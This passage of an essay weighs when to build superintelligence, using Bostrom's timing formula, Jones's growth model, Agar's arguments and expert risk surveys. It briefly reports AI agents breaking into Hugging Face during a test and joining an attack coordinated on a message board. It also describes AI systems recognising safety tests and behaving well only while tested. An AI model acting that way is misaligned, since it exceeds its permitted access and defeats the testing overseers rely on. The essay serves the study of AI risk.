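A third option, besides building a superintelligence now or never, is to build it later. Suppose that waiting ten years would cut the risk of dying in the launch from 20 to 10 per cent. A person with a 1 per cent chance of dying each year has a 90 per cent chance of surviving the wait (0.99¹⁰) and then a 90 per cent chance of surviving the launch. Her overall chance of survival is 81 per cent, slightly better than the 80 per cent she would have had without waiting. A person with a 5 per cent chance of dying each year, which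 is typical at around age 80, has only a 60 per cent chance of surviving the wait and a 54 per cent chance overall.

The break-even point is a yearly death rate of about 1.2 per cent, roughly that of somebody in their sixties in a rich country. If they consider only themselves, younger people should therefore wait and older or seriously ill people should not. Bostrom thought that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch. He also noted that grandparents may prefer delay for their grandchildren's sake, while the young may want an earlier launch for their parents' sake.

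For a risk that falls steadily, Bostrom derived the wait that gives the longest life expectancy:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ and m₁. If the number in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting doesn't help. With Bostrom's death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400, the formula gives these waits:

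| Risk today | Falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

If safety improves very quickly, a short wait is enough. If safety hardly improves, people die while waiting and get little in return. A long wait makes sense when the risk is high and falls at a moderate rate.

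The assumed death rate makes waiting look worse than it is. A rate of 1/40 is 2.5 per cent a year, but 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, less than 0.8 per cent of the world's population. Holding the rate constant gives the right average lifespan but puts far too many deaths in the first few years. Because today's population will get older, 1 per cent is closer for the next decade. At that rate, the best wait for a 20 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year is more than eight years, rather than eight months.

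Medical progress without superintelligence would also make waiting less dangerous. Bostrom considered a scenario in which we became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years. Fifty years of safety work would then involve no more risk of dying than a wait of less than ten years does now. He did not estimate how likely this scenario was.

Bostrom advised developers to reach the necessary capability quickly, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, an approach he called "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expected safety work to go fastest during the pause, because researchers could study the real machine instead of its weaker predecessors. He also warned that a pause could push work into secret or military projects, that a temporary ban could become permanent, or that computers could improve so much during a ban that progress would be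 explosive once it ended.

This advice assumes that the danger begins mainly at launch, but a superintelligence could also be dangerous before then. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test. Bostrom's model of safety testing has a similar weakness. In the model, a system with a 50 per cent chance of causing catastrophe fails half its tests, so it passes three in a row one time in eight. But a system that recognised the tests and behaved well during them could pass every time.

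In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström described the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he found abhorrent in present circumstances. He was 58 and worried that AI would kill him before he reached 65. At his age, whether to launch now or wait depends heavily on how much safer a delay would make the launch.

### Growth, jogging and the case against delay

Faster economic growth, like longer life, is a benefit to weigh against the risk of extinction. In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) asked under what conditions we should continue AI progress given that trade-off. Bostrom summarised the paper as considering how long a society should run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of killing everyone. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

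Suppose, for example, that AI makes incomes grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, and that people value a year of life at five times their yearly spending. A year of AI then brings them a gain worth 0.1 of a year's spending and an expected loss of 0.05 (1 per cent of five), so they should use it. But as they get richer, they value a year of life more highly relative to their spending. Once they value it at ten times their yearly spending, the expected loss also reaches 0.1, and they should stop.

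If each doubling of income improves life as much as the last one did, they should stop after about 50 years, having taken a total risk of 39 per cent. If each doubling improves life only half as much as the one before, they should stop after about six years and a total risk of 6 per cent. So people who agree about growth and danger can still reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about how much a rich person gains from becoming richer.

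In Jones's model, a much higher total risk is tolerable if AI also reduces mortality, because such an AI offers extra years of life in return for a risk to life, and people don't value those years less as they get richer. Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) extended the model to include progress on safety during a pause. A coding error initially affected its results on pausing, and the corrected version recommends a pause in some cases.

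In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016) argued against any delay to progress in AI. He accepted that nobody yet knew how to control a superintelligence. Nobody in 2016 could make a battery that would power a car for 600 kilometres either, but it was reasonable to plan for one because batteries kept improving, whereas it would have been silly to start building a cage for a living *Tyrannosaurus* fetched from the past. Agar thought that controlling a superintelligence was like the battery problem, and that a delay would only postpone the solution because it would come from progress in AI.

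Agar expected the first machines that act on their own to be clumsy. A computer studying cancer might form the goal of causing it, but somebody would notice and correct it when it began to recommend tobacco and sunbeds. He thought people could educate machines morally while they were still clumsy, as parents do with small children, and that a community of such machines would restrain its worst members. He compared the remaining danger to that of going for a run, which slightly raises your chance of a heart attack that morning but has benefits that justify the risk.

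The evidence so far is mixed for Agar. He was right that capable agents would arrive gradually and make mistakes that people could catch, and automated researchers have since found ways to reduce faults in other models. But he expected programmers to fix an AI's goal by rewriting the faulty code, and a trained network has no line of code that contains its goal. The community of agents on the ExploitGym message board also failed to restrain its members, since nearly all of those active during the attack took part. The battery comparison is weak because an AI can try to look better than it is, which a battery can't do. The jogging comparison leaves out the danger to other people, since a jogger who risks a heart attack is usually risking only their own life.

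### When future generations count

On an "impersonal" view, people who might live later also count, so the risk of extinction matters much more than the speed of the benefits. If humanity could last for a billion years, a ten-year delay would lose only one part in 100 million of its future. Bostrom made this argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he estimated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

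This doesn't mean waiting for ever, because something else might end humanity in the meantime. Suppose that danger is 0.1 per cent a year, which is an invented figure. The table compares waits for an AI risk that starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year. The last row leaves out ordinary deaths and counts only the chance of losing the whole future:

| What each year of waiting risks | Yearly rate | Best wait | AI risk at launch |
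|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deaths, at Bostrom's constant rate | 2.5% | 8 months | 19% |
| Ordinary deaths, nearer the actual rate | 1% | 8.6 years | 8% |
| Human extinction from another cause | 0.1% | 29 years | 1% |

Someone who holds the person-affecting view, that people who are never born lose nothing, can reject the last row. But many people who hold that view would still be sorry if humanity ended with them. Someone replying in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* suggested treating the view as one component of a more complicated ethics. If we also give some weight to people not yet born, the best wait will probably be longer than if we considered only existing people's life expectancy.

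### What the experts estimate

AI Impacts published the largest recent survey of AI researchers in September 2026, based on answers it collected in December 2024. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median researcher gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5 per cent in 2023. The mean was 18.3 per cent because a minority gave very high figures.

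Estimates varied widely around the median. Hanania noted in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers gave 1 per cent or less and another quarter gave 25 per cent or more. Only about 10 per cent of those invited replied, leaving 1,580 usable responses. AI Impacts thought that researchers at the leading companies were probably underrepresented. The answers also depended heavily on wording. Researchers expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but did not expect them to be able to take over every occupation until 2098.

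Several people inside or close to the companies have given higher figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and cites an estimate of about 50 per cent, with no timeframe, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 per cent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

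IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Hinton as saying that a 10 per cent risk within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", though nobody knew how to estimate it. Yudkowsky doesn't give a percentage, but he says that if anyone builds a superintelligence with present methods, everyone dies, which would put the risk above even Bostrom's break-even point.

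Sceptics' estimates are far lower. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has called extinction by AI less likely than extinction by an asteroid. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 was 0.38 per cent among forecasters with excellent records and 3 per cent among specialists. Those forecasts predate most of the evidence from trained systems. More recently, Bloomberg wrote, in an article that Insider.gr published in Greek, that AI would probably not kill us all but that the odds were worryingly high.

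Some of the larger figures are for disasters less severe than extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) consulted 272 experts, who thought that 18 of 24 kinds of risk each had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe within five years. A million deaths or $100 billion in losses would count as a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that even the collapse of civilisation doesn't imply extinction, because something would still have to kill all the survivors.

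None of these percentages can be used directly in Bostrom's formula, where x is the chance that everyone dies. AI Impacts' figure includes permanent loss of power, which people could survive. Whether a misaligned superintelligence would spare people is a separate dispute. A general estimate also includes the possibility that nobody builds a superintelligence. If somebody puts the overall risk at 10 per cent and the chance that anyone builds a superintelligence at 50 per cent, and all the danger comes from superintelligence, the risk from building one is 20 per cent. A commenter on Hanania's article observed that an AI able to cure every disease is also much more likely to be able to kill us.

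Nearly all the estimates are still far below 97 per cent, so a selfish person who trusted Bostrom's assumptions would prefer building a superintelligence to never having one. Whether to build it soon depends more on how quickly safety work is reducing the risk, which none of these estimates measures. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.
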